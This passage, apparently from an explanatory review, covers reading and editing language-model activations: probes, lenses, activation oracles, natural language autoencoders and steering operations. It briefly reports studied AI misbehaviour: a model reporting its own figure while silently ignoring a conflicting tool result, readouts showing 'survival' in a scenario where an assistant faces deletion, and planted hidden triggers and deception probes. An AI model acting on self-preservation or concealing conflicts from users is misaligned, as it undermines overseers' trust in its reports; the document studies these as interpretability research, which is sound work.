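# Reading and Editing a Language Model's Activations as an Alternative to Prompting

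## Prompts, activations and the case for editing activations

A large language model takes in a text and computes, for every entry in its vocabulary, the probability that the entry comes next. People who want different output usually change the text. But in computing those probabilities, the model also produces many intermediate vectors (lists of numbers) called activations, and anyone with access to the running model can inspect and change them without changing the text. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) named the practice of changing activations "activation engineering"; it is also called representation engineering. An early antecedent, according to Turner and colleagues, is the Plug-and-Play Language Model of 2020, which used a separate classifier to push activations towards a chosen attribute.

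The case for editing activations depends on how a model turns text into output, which is easiest to see by following one short prompt from start to finish.

### One prompt through a transformer

Given the prompt "The river rose until the bank was", a language model has to supply the next word. "Bank" could mean the edge of a river or a place that holds money. The standard design for language models is the transformer, a stack of layers that all do the same kind of work with different weights, which are numbers set by training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 24 layers and a vocabulary of 201,088 entries for gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights anyone can download.

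A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, the entries of that vocabulary. Common words are usually one token each, so this prompt has seven. The tokenizer splits rarer words into several tokens. In the Claude model that *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examines, for example, "crookedly" ends in a separate token, "edly".

The model then looks up each token in a table with one row of 2,880 numbers per vocabulary entry. It fetches the same row for "bank" here as it would in "The bank approved the loan". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) compares this row to a context-free definition, useful for guessing common two-word sequences but little else.

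That row is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The picture comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the work of layer $l$ at position $i$ as two additions:

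$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1})$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

Attn is the attention block and FFN is the feed-forward block. Both rescale their input first, which the formulas leave out. Here, an activation is one of the vectors $x_i^l$, the model's internal state at one layer for one token. For this prompt, gpt-oss-20b computes 168 activations (seven tokens times 24 layers), or 483,840 numbers.

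Attention is the only operation that makes the vectors of different tokens depend on one another, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) points out. Each layer has many attention heads working side by side. From the vector at every position, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$ it compares that position's query with the keys of all positions up to and including $i$, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. In the notation of Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, with $d_k$ the length of a key:

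$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

If an attention head has learned weights that make the query from "bank" match the key from "river", most of what the head adds to the residual stream at "bank" comes from "river". A few layers in, the vector at "bank" has moved from its original row in the embedding table towards the riverside sense of the word.

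The condition $j \le i$ means that "bank" can draw on "river" but not the reverse. Beckmann and Queloz mention a second restriction in a footnote, and it matters a good deal for editing. A head in layer 3 can draw only on what earlier positions hold at layer 3, not on what those positions compute in later layers.

The feed-forward block processes each position separately. Beckmann and Queloz say it combines what attention has brought in and adds associated information stored in the weights. At "bank", for example, it might add information about flooding.

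After layer 24 the model takes the vector at the last position, "was", and multiplies it by another table, the unembedding matrix, to get one score per vocabulary entry. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p = \text{softmax}(x_n^{L} W_U)$$

where $n$ is the last position and $L$ the last layer. The last position is the right one to use because, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes, it is the only one with access to the whole input. One would expect "flooded" or "underwater" to come out well ahead of "closed". The model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and goes round again.

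The model reuses its work on earlier tokens, though. Later tokens cannot alter earlier ones, so the keys and values for the seven prompt tokens stay valid, and the model keeps them in memory in the KV cache. Tarasov and colleagues distinguish prefill, a single pass over the whole prompt, from decode, the one-token steps that follow. In a decode step, the model computes vectors only for the new token and compares its query with the stored keys. In gpt-oss-20b, the cache holds 1,024 numbers per token per layer, made up of eight keys and eight values of 64 numbers each. After prefill, the prompt affects later tokens only through these stored keys and values.

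Some current models depart from this picture. DeepSeek-V4, an open model series (DeepSeek, 2026), widens the residual stream into several parallel streams. Each block takes a weighted mix of them as input and spreads its output back over them. DeepSeek-V4 also compresses the stored keys and values along the length of the text, so there is no longer one entry per token. The smaller model of the series has four streams, and *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) reports that a typical block effectively uses about two, with the dominant one changing from layer to layer. The activation at a given layer and token is then four vectors, and anyone editing it has to decide which to change. According to *Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026), most existing interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not apply directly to models with several.

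### Where a prompt acts and where an edit acts

Suppose someone wants the model to continue the sentence as if "bank" meant the financial kind.

They could change the text. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, define prompt steering as adding instructions or examples to the original prompt to bring out some attribute in the response, with the weights unchanged. Here that might mean putting "From the business pages:" in front. The new tokens get their own vectors, keys and values, and the heads at "bank" and "was" can match those keys too. The model still looks up the same row for "bank". How far the vector there moves in later layers depends on how much attention weight the new tokens receive, which the writer of the prompt can't directly control. The added text does shift the activations of the tokens after it, so the two methods are more similar than they look. If the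 same words come after the sentence instead, the vector at "bank" cannot change, because no position draws on later ones. Only the positions from the new words onward can use them.

Or they could leave the text alone and make an activation edit: any change to activations while the model runs, with its weights and prompt left as they are. They choose a layer and a position, say layer 12 and the sixth token, and alter the vector there before layer 13 takes it in. The simplest alteration is an addition,

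$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $h$ is the activation, $v$ a steering vector (a direction that makes some property of the output more or less likely) and $\alpha$ a number that sets the strength. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also describes removing a direction from the activation altogether, and swapping the amounts of two directions while everything at right angles to both stays put.

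The change spreads in a way that follows from the architecture. At "bank", layers 13 to 24 now work from the altered vector. The keys and values they compute there are different, and "was" draws on them in those same layers. They also go into the store. Once there, a key-value pair may contribute to every later decoding step, as *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) observes, so one change to one vector can go on affecting the output for the rest of the response. (In half of the layers of gpt-oss this holds only while the token is among the most recent 128, since those layers look back no further.)

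The edit changes only one of the routes by which the riverside sense reaches the output. The keys and values for "bank" in layers 1 to 12 were computed before the edit, and "was" still draws on them. The vectors at "river" are also unchanged at every layer and still available. Later layers may also undo the edit. Elhage and colleagues write that information added to the stream persists unless another layer actively deletes it, and they saw hints that some components do this by writing the negative of what they read. An edit at "bank" after layer 24 cannot affect the word after "was", because no attention remains to carry it there.

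Fine-tuning, a third option, continues the model's training on new examples and so changes its weights, the matrices that produce every query, key, value and feed-forward output. This affects how the model processes every prompt until someone restores the old weights, whereas an edit to the activations ends when the person running the model stops applying it and clears the stored keys and values. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning, and that one can combine either with prompting.

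Turner and colleagues list two other places to intervene. One is the choice of tokens after the model has computed its scores. The other is the token embeddings, the vectors that go into the first layer. Soft prompts intervene on these embeddings. They are a borderline case because they enter the model where text does but need not correspond to any text.

### Five premises

The argument for editing activations is roughly that a prompt affects a model's output only through the activations it produces. If we can read from those activations how the model has interpreted its input, we can correct that interpretation directly instead of searching for a wording that has the right effect. The full argument has five premises.

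1. What the model has made of its input can be read from its activations. It would count against this if readouts (methods that turn an activation into something a person can read, such as a label or a sentence) did no better than a guess from the prompt alone.
2. What one reads there is what drives the output. It would count against this if changing the part of the activation that a readout picks out left the output as it was.
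3. One can change it and leave the rest intact. It would count against this if edits strong enough to work also damaged fluency, facts or unrelated behaviour.
4. Changing it gives control that rewriting the prompt does not give, or gives the same control more cheaply. It would count against this if a competently written prompt did as well on the same task for no more effort or computation.
5. One can do it on the models people use. It would count against this if those models were reachable only through services that take in text and give back text.

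Some uses need only some of the premises. Someone who only wants more cheerful output needs premises 3 to 5, because they can add a vector and look at the result without reading the activations first. Premises 1 and 2 matter for the more ambitious use of noticing and correcting a specific error, such as the model taking "bank" in the wrong sense. If premise 4 fails, editing may still be a good research tool, but there is little reason to prefer it to prompting for practical tasks.

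The first premise does not establish the second. A readout that finds "river" in the vector at "bank" may have found a trace of the earlier word that no later layer uses. Beckmann and Queloz discuss this problem when they consider what makes something inside a model a representation. The criteria they take up from recent philosophical work require more than correlation. The internal state must help cause the model's behaviour towards the thing represented, and the model must exploit that state in a way that explains why the model succeeds. Only an intervention can test this, so evidence for the second premise has to come from edits.

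The superposition hypothesis, which Beckmann and Queloz treat as a working hypothesis, raises a doubt about premise 3. It holds that a model represents more properties than its vectors have dimensions by giving the properties directions that are not quite at right angles. Adding to an activation along one direction then also changes it along others. If two directions are 88 degrees apart, adding ten units along the first adds about a third of a unit along the second. This effect is small for any one pair of directions, but there may be a great many pairs.

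Premise 4 has the boldest argument. Turner and colleagues imagine a model trained to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. It may contain the machinery for both eloquence and mathematics, but none of its training text is both eloquent and mathematical. An accurate imitator therefore gives eloquent mathematical prose a low probability, and there may be no prompt that produces it. An edit might activate both kinds of machinery at once. The argument assumes that the two mechanisms are separable and work properly when they run together, which is a more demanding version of premise 3. It also assumes that the model faithfully imitates its training text. This is a fair idealisation of a model trained only to predict text, but it fits much less well once the model has been further trained to follow instructions, because asking for eloquent mathematics may then be enough.

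## Reading what a model has represented about its input

Premise 1 is hard to test because a model computes its activations from the prompt, so almost anything a readout reveals could also have come from reading the prompt. For example, we learn very little by reading "river" from the vector at "bank" if "river" appears four tokens earlier. A readout is useful only when it reveals something a careful reader of the prompt would not have guessed, such as that the model has taken "bank" in the wrong sense or is about to answer in the wrong language.

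Readouts differ mainly in how much they can express. The simplest gives a number for a property that someone chose in advance, while the most elaborate uses a second language model to write free-form descriptions. Because that model can write anything, its descriptions can include made-up details.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier whose input is an activation. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), which uses probes to predict words several tokens ahead, defines it as

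$$p = \text{softmax}(W h + b)$$

where $h$ is the activation and $W$ and $b$ hold numbers fitted to labelled examples. Each row of $W$ is a direction, and the score for a label depends on how far the activation extends along that label's direction. To build a probe for "bank", a researcher would run a few hundred sentences through the model, mark each as riverside or financial, collect the activations at "bank" and fit two rows. A probe this simple can only weigh and add. If it succeeds, the information was already there in an easily usable form, as *How Much is Left?* (2026) argues about a probe that estimates how many tokens a model still has to write.

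*No Answer Needed* (2025) trains probes on activations taken after a model has read a question but before it has generated any of its answer. The paper reports that the probes predict whether the answer will be correct, which the prompt doesn't state.

Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to character with persona vectors. A persona vector is a difference-in-means direction for a trait such as sycophancy, computed as the average activation on replies that show the trait minus the average on replies that show its opposite. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, built them for eight traits in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. For each trait, another model wrote 40 situations and five pairs of opposed system prompts (the standing instructions that set up a chatbot). Llama responded to every situation under every prompt, giving 400 replies per trait.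 A judge model rated how strongly each reply showed the trait, and before computing the vector, the researchers dropped replies that didn't show the side their prompt asked for.

To predict how a new system prompt will turn out, they take the activation $h$ at the prompt's last token and measure how far it extends along the persona vector $v$:

$$s = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

At that point the chatbot has not written anything. Karny and colleagues checked the scores on 25 system prompts per trait, which a model had written to express the trait at five levels. The correlation between the requested level and the score was 0.85 to 0.95 for empathy, sociability, formality, humour and toxicity, about 0.75 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.58 for hallucination. These correlations are the square roots of the R² values they report.

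These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. They relate the score to the level that a prompt asked for, which anyone could read off the prompt, rather than to the trait in the replies. The researchers also picked the layer with the highest average R² on such prompts, which slightly inflates the correlations. A user study with 80 people does not establish that the scores are more accurate than guesswork, which premise 1 requires. Participants misjudged eleven of fifteen traits of the chatbots they had set up, but the researchers measured their error against the persona scores themselves, so the scores may have been wrong instead.

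A better test uses replies that the model goes on to write. He and Jiralerspong (2026), in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, had Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, write four answers to each of 500,000 prompts from a collection of chatbot conversations. They averaged the activations over each answer and trained other networks to predict that average from the prompt's activations alone. Then they took probes that detect behaviours such as deception in real answers and applied them to the predicted averages. On held-out prompts, probing one network's predictions identified the behaviour better than probing the prompt's activations directly. This was true for all four groups of behaviours tested, though some gains were small, and the labels came from another model with little human checking.

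Another result from the same study casts some doubt on premise 1. Activations from Qwen2.5-7B, an older model given the same prompts, predicted the answers of Qwen3.5-9B and Google's Gemma 4 nearly as well as those models' own activations did. Predicting from another model's activations is fairly close to guessing from the prompt alone. The forecasts therefore seem to rely mostly on information that any competent language model extracts from the prompt, and much less on how the target model in particular processes it.

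Probes also tend to fail when the setting changes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested ten probes on predicting whether a model's output would contain a certain marker, using the activation just before the model began its reasoning. The best probe had a median AUC of 0.661 over four benchmarks. (AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The contrastive directions, a family that includes persona vectors, had medians between 0.45 and 0.56. One of them reached 0.931 on a single benchmark, so testing it only there would have made it look excellent.

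Even an accurate probe leaves premise 2 open, which is why *How Much is Left?* avoids calling its length estimate a plan.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

A probe can only test for a property that someone chose in advance. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, requires no such choice and no training. It takes a vector from an earlier layer, skips the remaining layers, and applies the unembedding matrix, which the model normally uses only after its last layer. This produces a ranked list of words.

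The logit lens works tolerably in late layers, where the vector already resembles its final form, but badly in early ones, because layer 5 may not use the same directions as layer 24 for the same content. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, called the logit lens "often brittle" and fitted a correction for each layer, a matrix multiplication plus a constant. Their tuned lens predicted the model's output more reliably. But the correction is trained to match the model's own output, and according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the tuned lens therefore tends to skip ahead to the answer. Given "The colour of the planet fourth from the Sun is", it may show "red" without showing "Mars", the intermediate step of interest.

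The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts from a causal question: if an activation changed slightly, which words would become more likely? Let $\delta$ be a small change to the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. It spreads through the remaining layers and shifts the last-layer vector at position $t$ and at every later position $t'$. For a small enough $\delta$ the shift is close to linear:

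$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\, \delta$$

The fraction on the right is a matrix called the Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which number $i$ of the last-layer vector moves when number $j$ of the activation moves. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* computes such matrices for a thousand prompts and averages them over prompts, over positions $t$, and over $t'$, which runs from $t$ to the end of the text. If $D^{(p)}_{t,t'}$ is the Jacobian from position $t$ to position $t'$ in prompt $p$, and $N$ is the number of such matrices, the average is

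$$J_\ell = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{p} \sum_{t} \sum_{t' \ge t} D^{(p)}_{t,t'}$$

This leaves one square matrix per layer. For gpt-oss-20b it would have 2,880 rows and columns, or about 8.3 million numbers. To read an activation, one replaces all the remaining layers by this matrix and then finishes as the model does, with a rescaling step and the unembedding matrix (which stands on the left here because the activation is written as a column):

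$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix, which changes nothing, gives back the logit lens.

The method works mainly because of the averaging. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with how that prompt uses the concept. Suppose the prompt ends with "Answer A if the bank is beside a river and B if it holds money." A nudge towards the riverside sense makes "A" more likely, so a single-prompt Jacobian would translate that sense as "A". Across a thousand unrelated prompts, these prompt-specific effects vary in direction and largely cancel, while the same nudge still makes words like "river" and "shore" a bit more likely. Averaging over later positions includes words the model might output later as well as the next one.

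In one demonstration, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while computing 3² − 2 without writing it down. At a token partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine" and "seven" in later ones. A reader could work out the answer from the prompt, but could not tell from the prompt or the output that the model was doing the calculation at that token.

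The lens also misses a good deal. It can only list single tokens, and in roughly the first third of the layers its lists are mostly noise. More importantly, whether a property appears in the lens can depend on the task. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked to continue a passage whose next word had to be an adjective, it supplied one, but the word "adjective" appeared nowhere in the lens. When it was asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared in the lens at three positions in the same passage. The model used the property both times, so an empty readout is no evidence that the model has overlooked something.

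Some of the early-layer noise turns out to come from the instrument. The post *R-lens* reasons that errors build up as one computes derivatives backwards through many layers, and it treats certain nonlinear steps as constants to limit this. In a prompt about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the modified lens lists "Japan" at the token "sushi" from layer 2, against layer 14 for the J-lens. (One might wonder whether layer 2 is already answering the question or just associating two words.)

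Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) adopted that change and added another. The J-lens weights all token positions equally in its average, although some contribute very noisy derivatives. Their J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which in practice mostly exclude the clusters that give poor lists. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace $J_\ell$ in the formula above. The J++ lens also filters out spurious words afterwards. They report that it reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either predecessor, but present this as an early result.

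How much these lenses help seems to depend on the model's size. *R-lens* found no gain over the J-lens on the smallest models it tested, and the largest gain on the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *J-Lens*, an attempted replication on GPT-2, a small and old model, reports that the plain logit lens ranked the correct answer higher than the J-lens did in all eleven layers. It fitted its matrices on 30 text sequences and then on 150, instead of a thousand, so the result is probably weak evidence about large models.

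### Models trained to answer questions about activations

Someone still has to interpret a list of words. "Russian, accent, translate" could mean that the user is Russian, that the text is about Russia, or that a translation comes next. An activation oracle avoids this problem by answering in sentences. It is a language model that takes an activation and a question, such as "What language is this text in?", as input. Researchers train it on examples whose answers they already know.

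*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes several oracles trained from Claude Opus 4.6. In a typical training example, a user asks the assistant to build its next reply around a paradox in quantum mechanics, and a later message invites it to raise any idea. The oracle receives an activation from this exchange and is asked how the assistant engages the user. The researchers know that the right answer mentions quantum paradoxes because the earlier instruction set the topic. Some of the oracles were first trained on a simpler task, reproducing up to 50 tokens of the text that led up to an activation. This took little compute and often worked well, but on one test, the oracles with the most of this training attempted to reproduce the text instead of answering the question.

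The main restriction is that training requires known answers. Researchers can only train on properties they can arrange in advance, and they have to hope that the skill carries over to the ones they care about. The results were also fragile. Rewording a question shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a reply to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, produced a confident story about how memorable a brand name was. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute part of this to their minimal training recipe, which used a single narrow set of questions, so better oracles may well be possible.

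More data would not obviously solve the problem that a question can suggest its own answer. If an oracle is asked whether the model represents the user as a Russian speaker, a plausible "yes" might come from the activation or from the question, and the reader has no easy way to tell which.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) takes no question. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, a copy cut off after layer $\ell$, reads only that description and tries to produce the original activation. Training pushes both to make the reconstruction error small:

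$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)} \left[ \lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2 \right]$$

Here $h$ is an activation scaled to length one, $z$ a description that the verbalizer $AV$ has written for it, and $AR(z)$ the reconstructor's attempt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turn this error into a score, the fraction of variance explained (FVE). With $V$ for the error that one would make by always answering with the average activation, it is

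$$\text{FVE} = \frac{V - \mathcal{L}}{V}$$

which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than the average, and 1 if it is perfect.

The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer can't, because it outputs words, which are discrete and can't be adjusted by small amounts. It learns by reinforcement instead. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, the descriptions that give a smaller reconstruction error get a higher reward, and training makes those descriptions more likely.

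The objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even to be in English. In early experiments without precautions, some runs drifted into garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off snippets of text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features that a language model would be using there to predict what comes next. They then train both halves of the NLA on pairs of activations and these summaries. Opus 4.5 sees only the text, not the activation, so at this stage the NLA learns to imitate guesses based on the text alone. This training brings the FVE to about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

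The tests only partly support attributing that rise to information the verbalizer drew from the activation beyond what the summaries contained. On five tasks with known answers, such as inferring facts about a user, the descriptions became more informative as training went on, but some of the gains were small. On a classification task, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a language model given the full prompt would probably do well on all five. The tests compare one NLA with another, so they can't show whether using an NLA works better than reading the prompt.

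#### An English prompt with a Russian answer

Anthropic's pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6 covered a case in which early training versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the user wrote in English and mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian.

When a model answered in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the NLA descriptions token by token and found references to Russian before the word "vodka", where the prompt held no plausible cue. The model still answered in Russian when they changed "vodka" to "champagne", which suggests that the word didn't trigger the switch. They then counted language names in the descriptions for five transcripts, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. Each time, the language of the eventual reply appeared in the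 descriptions well before the reply began, and mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

The descriptions repeatedly presented the user as a non-native English speaker who "really" spoke Russian. This suggested that the fine-tuning data might contain prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the replies in the original language. Such examples would teach a model to search English prompts for faint signs of the user's real language. The team looked for them in the training data and found them.

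A single case could hardly give better evidence for premise 1. A careful reader of the prompt would have wrongly blamed the vodka, while the readout pointed to a specific fault that someone could look up. But the model switched languages in all five transcripts, so we can't tell from them how often an NLA would name a foreign language when the model went on to answer in English. Also, a verbalizer starts as a copy of a Claude model, often a fairly early version, so it may have picked up the same habit from the same faulty data. The diagnosis would still be right in that case, but less of it would have come from the activation.

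In a second case from the same checks, Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum with a code tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. It reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on its own figure. The researchers checked this independently with an attribution graph, which estimates how much individual sparse autoencoder features (directions learned by a network that rebuilds activations from a few active parts) contributed to an output. The graph supported this explanation, showing that the model attended more to its earlier answer than to the tool's.

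#### How far to believe the descriptions

Verbalizers make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stays roughly flat through training. For example, the Opus 4.6 NLA asserted that a passage about Korean historical records mentioned a particular royal chronicle, but the passage did not. As here, most false claims are on topic, and claims about names or quotations are false more often than claims about themes. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of a text, claims that recurred across tokens were true more often than claims that appeared once. They read the NLA's output for recurring themes and ignore the details.

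The reconstructor was also tested as a way to detect false claims in the description. If a claim reflects the activation, deleting that claim should make the reconstruction worse. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to judge any single claim.

These checks all test claims about the text, which can be compared with the text itself. People want an NLA for its claims about what the model is thinking, which can't be checked this way.

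The two halves might develop a private code that hides the real message in word choice or order. The team tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information can't depend on the exact wording.

Researchers outside Anthropic have tested the warm start by retraining NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, changing only Claude's summaries. In one run, every summary ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed this sentence within 100 steps, presumably because words that never vary don't help with reconstruction. In another run, they told Claude to write statements that were related to the text but false. Only 0.7% of the resulting NLA's claims were true of the text, yet it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normally trained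 NLA. In the normally trained NLA, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

So a description can be almost entirely false and still let the reconstructor rebuild the activation. One likely reason is that descriptions usually end by quoting the final token, which carries much of the information and was correct even in the false summaries. Another is that the false statements vary regularly with the real topic, so the reconstructor can learn what they stand for. The paraphrasing test would not catch this, because a false statement about dogs that regularly stands for a fact about baking can still be decoded after translation into French.

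Qwen2.5-7B is small and old, and these runs used little data. For the much larger Opus 4.6 NLA, the outside researchers report true rates of 64% for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Its FVE is 0.61, lower than that of either small NLA, so better reconstruction doesn't explain why its descriptions are more truthful.

### Example texts that one can check

A description can't be fed back through the model to see whether it is right. An example text can. Researchers have long interpreted directions by searching a large body of text for passages that activate them strongly, but the search finds only what the collection happens to contain. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, train a model to write the passages instead. They call it a Maximally-Activating Example Metamodel, or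 MAEM. It starts as a copy of the model under study, receives a direction $v$, and writes a text $x$. The unmodified model then reads that text, and the score is

$$s(v, x) = \max_t \cos(v, h_t(x))$$

where $h_t(x)$ is the model's activation at token $t$, and the cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. First the MAEM learns from pairs of activations and the text that preceded them. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for this score. There are no summaries by Claude and no learned reconstructor, and anyone who can run the model can verify the score of any text.

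They trained one for layer 42 of Qwen3.6-27B. On held-out activations, after removing the component that all activations share, a single MAEM text reached an average cosine similarity of 0.80, and the best of 64 reached 0.87. The best match from a search through ten million tokens reached 0.60, and NLA descriptions reached between 0.64 and 0.74. The comparison with NLA is a bit unfair because its descriptions are meant to describe an activation, not reproduce it. The MAEM texts were also about as fluent as the passages that produced the activations.

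A harder test is whether the texts mention something that the prompt implies but never states. For the prompt "The large mammal whose name rhymes with 'chair' appears on the state flag of", a MAEM text read from the last token begins "This brown bear, also known as a grizzly bear". De Schamphelaere and colleagues ran several readouts on such prompts and counted how often the target word appeared in any of eight outputs or, for the J-lens, in its top ten words.

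| Readout | Unstated concept behind a short passage (102 items) | Unstated link in a factual prompt (92 items) |
|---|---|---|
| NLA | 48.0% | 81.5% |
| MAEM | 28.4% | 50.0% |
| J-lens, eight layers pooled | 15.7% | 41.3% |
| J-lens, layer 42 only | 10.8% | 20.7% |
| Search through ten million tokens | 8.8% | 31.5% |

The NLA leads, but its outputs are about four times as long, which gives the word more chances to appear. When the researchers had a judge model score the outputs and corrected for its tendency to answer yes, the NLA's lead on short passages shrank to 38% against 31%, which is within the noise, while its lead on the factual prompts held up.

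These scores may overstate what the model under study has represented, because verbalizers and MAEMs are language models capable of making inferences themselves. If an activation carries only "large mammal, rhymes with chair", either could solve the riddle and write "bear". Running the text through the model again does not rule this out, because the score measures how close the passage as a whole comes to the activation, not which word brought it close. The J-lens is a single matrix and can't solve riddles, so its lower scores may be more trustworthy. Agreement between the two kinds of readout is stronger evidence than either alone. In a test scenario where emails tell an AI assistant that it faces deletion at five o'clock, MAEM texts read from the first colon of a timestamp were about deletion and survival, and the J-lens list at the same colon included "survival".

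MAEMs also miss some directions and triggers. In one test, 64 attempts failed to activate 6.5% of the directions from a sparse autoencoder at all, and failures were common for directions that track position, such as being inside a list or table. When the researchers planted hidden triggers in the model, the trigger appeared in 69% of MAEM text samples if it was a theme like Norway or violins, but in none if it was a three-digit code.

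De Schamphelaere and colleagues also had the model process a neutral sentence for each of 21 topics, with an instruction either to focus on the topic or just to mention it. The instruction to focus produced 5 hits out of 21, and the other produced 12. If MAEM texts tracked what the model was concentrating on, the instruction to focus should have produced more hits than the instruction to mention. The researchers suspect that the readout may pick up whatever the prompt has made prominent, whether or not the model is concentrating on it.

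## How an edit to activations is built and applied

Testing whether the information read from an activation drives the output (premise 2) requires changing the activation and then running the rest of the model. Most edits add a direction, remove one, set how much of one is present, or swap two.

### Four operations on a vector

Suppose activations held only three numbers, and the activation at some token were $h = (3, 4, 0)$. Take $v = (0, 0, 1)$ as the steering vector and 2 as the strength. Addition gives

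$$h' = h + \alpha v = (3, 4, 0) + 2\,(0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 2)$$

To remove a direction, one measures how far the activation extends along it and subtracts exactly that much, an operation known as projecting it out:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

For $(3, 4, 2)$ the fraction equals 2, so projection gives $(3, 4, 0)$ again. Subtracting a fixed $2v$ also gives this result. But if the activation were already $(3, 4, 0)$, projection would leave it unchanged, while subtracting $2v$ would produce $(3, 4, -2)$, which has a component in the direction opposite to $v$.

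This example is simpler than real cases because removing $v$ changes only the third number. Real directions overlap, so removing one changes others. For example, removing the direction $v = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$ from $(3, 4, 0)$ gives $(1.92, 4, -1.44)$.

Clamping sets the amount of a direction to a chosen value $c$, however much was there before. For a $v$ of length one:

$$h' = h + (c - h \cdot v)\, v$$

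With $v = (0, 0, 1)$ and $c = 5$, both $(3, 4, 0)$ and $(3, 4, 2)$ become $(3, 4, 5)$. Removal is the case $c = 0$.

Researchers often clamp the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) describe the procedure in *Steering LLMs?*. An encoder turns the activation $h$ into a long list $z$ of feature values, most of them zero, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximate activation $\hat{h}(z)$. The approximation is never perfect, so they first store the error $e = h - \hat{h}(z)$. Then they set feature $f$ to a chosen value $c$, decode the altered list, and add $e$ back. Without that last step, the edit would slightly change the activation even if every feature kept its value.

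Most of this cancels out. The decoder is linear, so only the edited feature makes a difference:

$$h' = h + (c - z_f)\, d_f$$

where $d_f$ is the direction that the decoder assigns to feature $f$. Clamping a feature is therefore an addition whose strength depends on the input.

A swap exchanges the amounts of two directions. Put the two vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* writes the operation as

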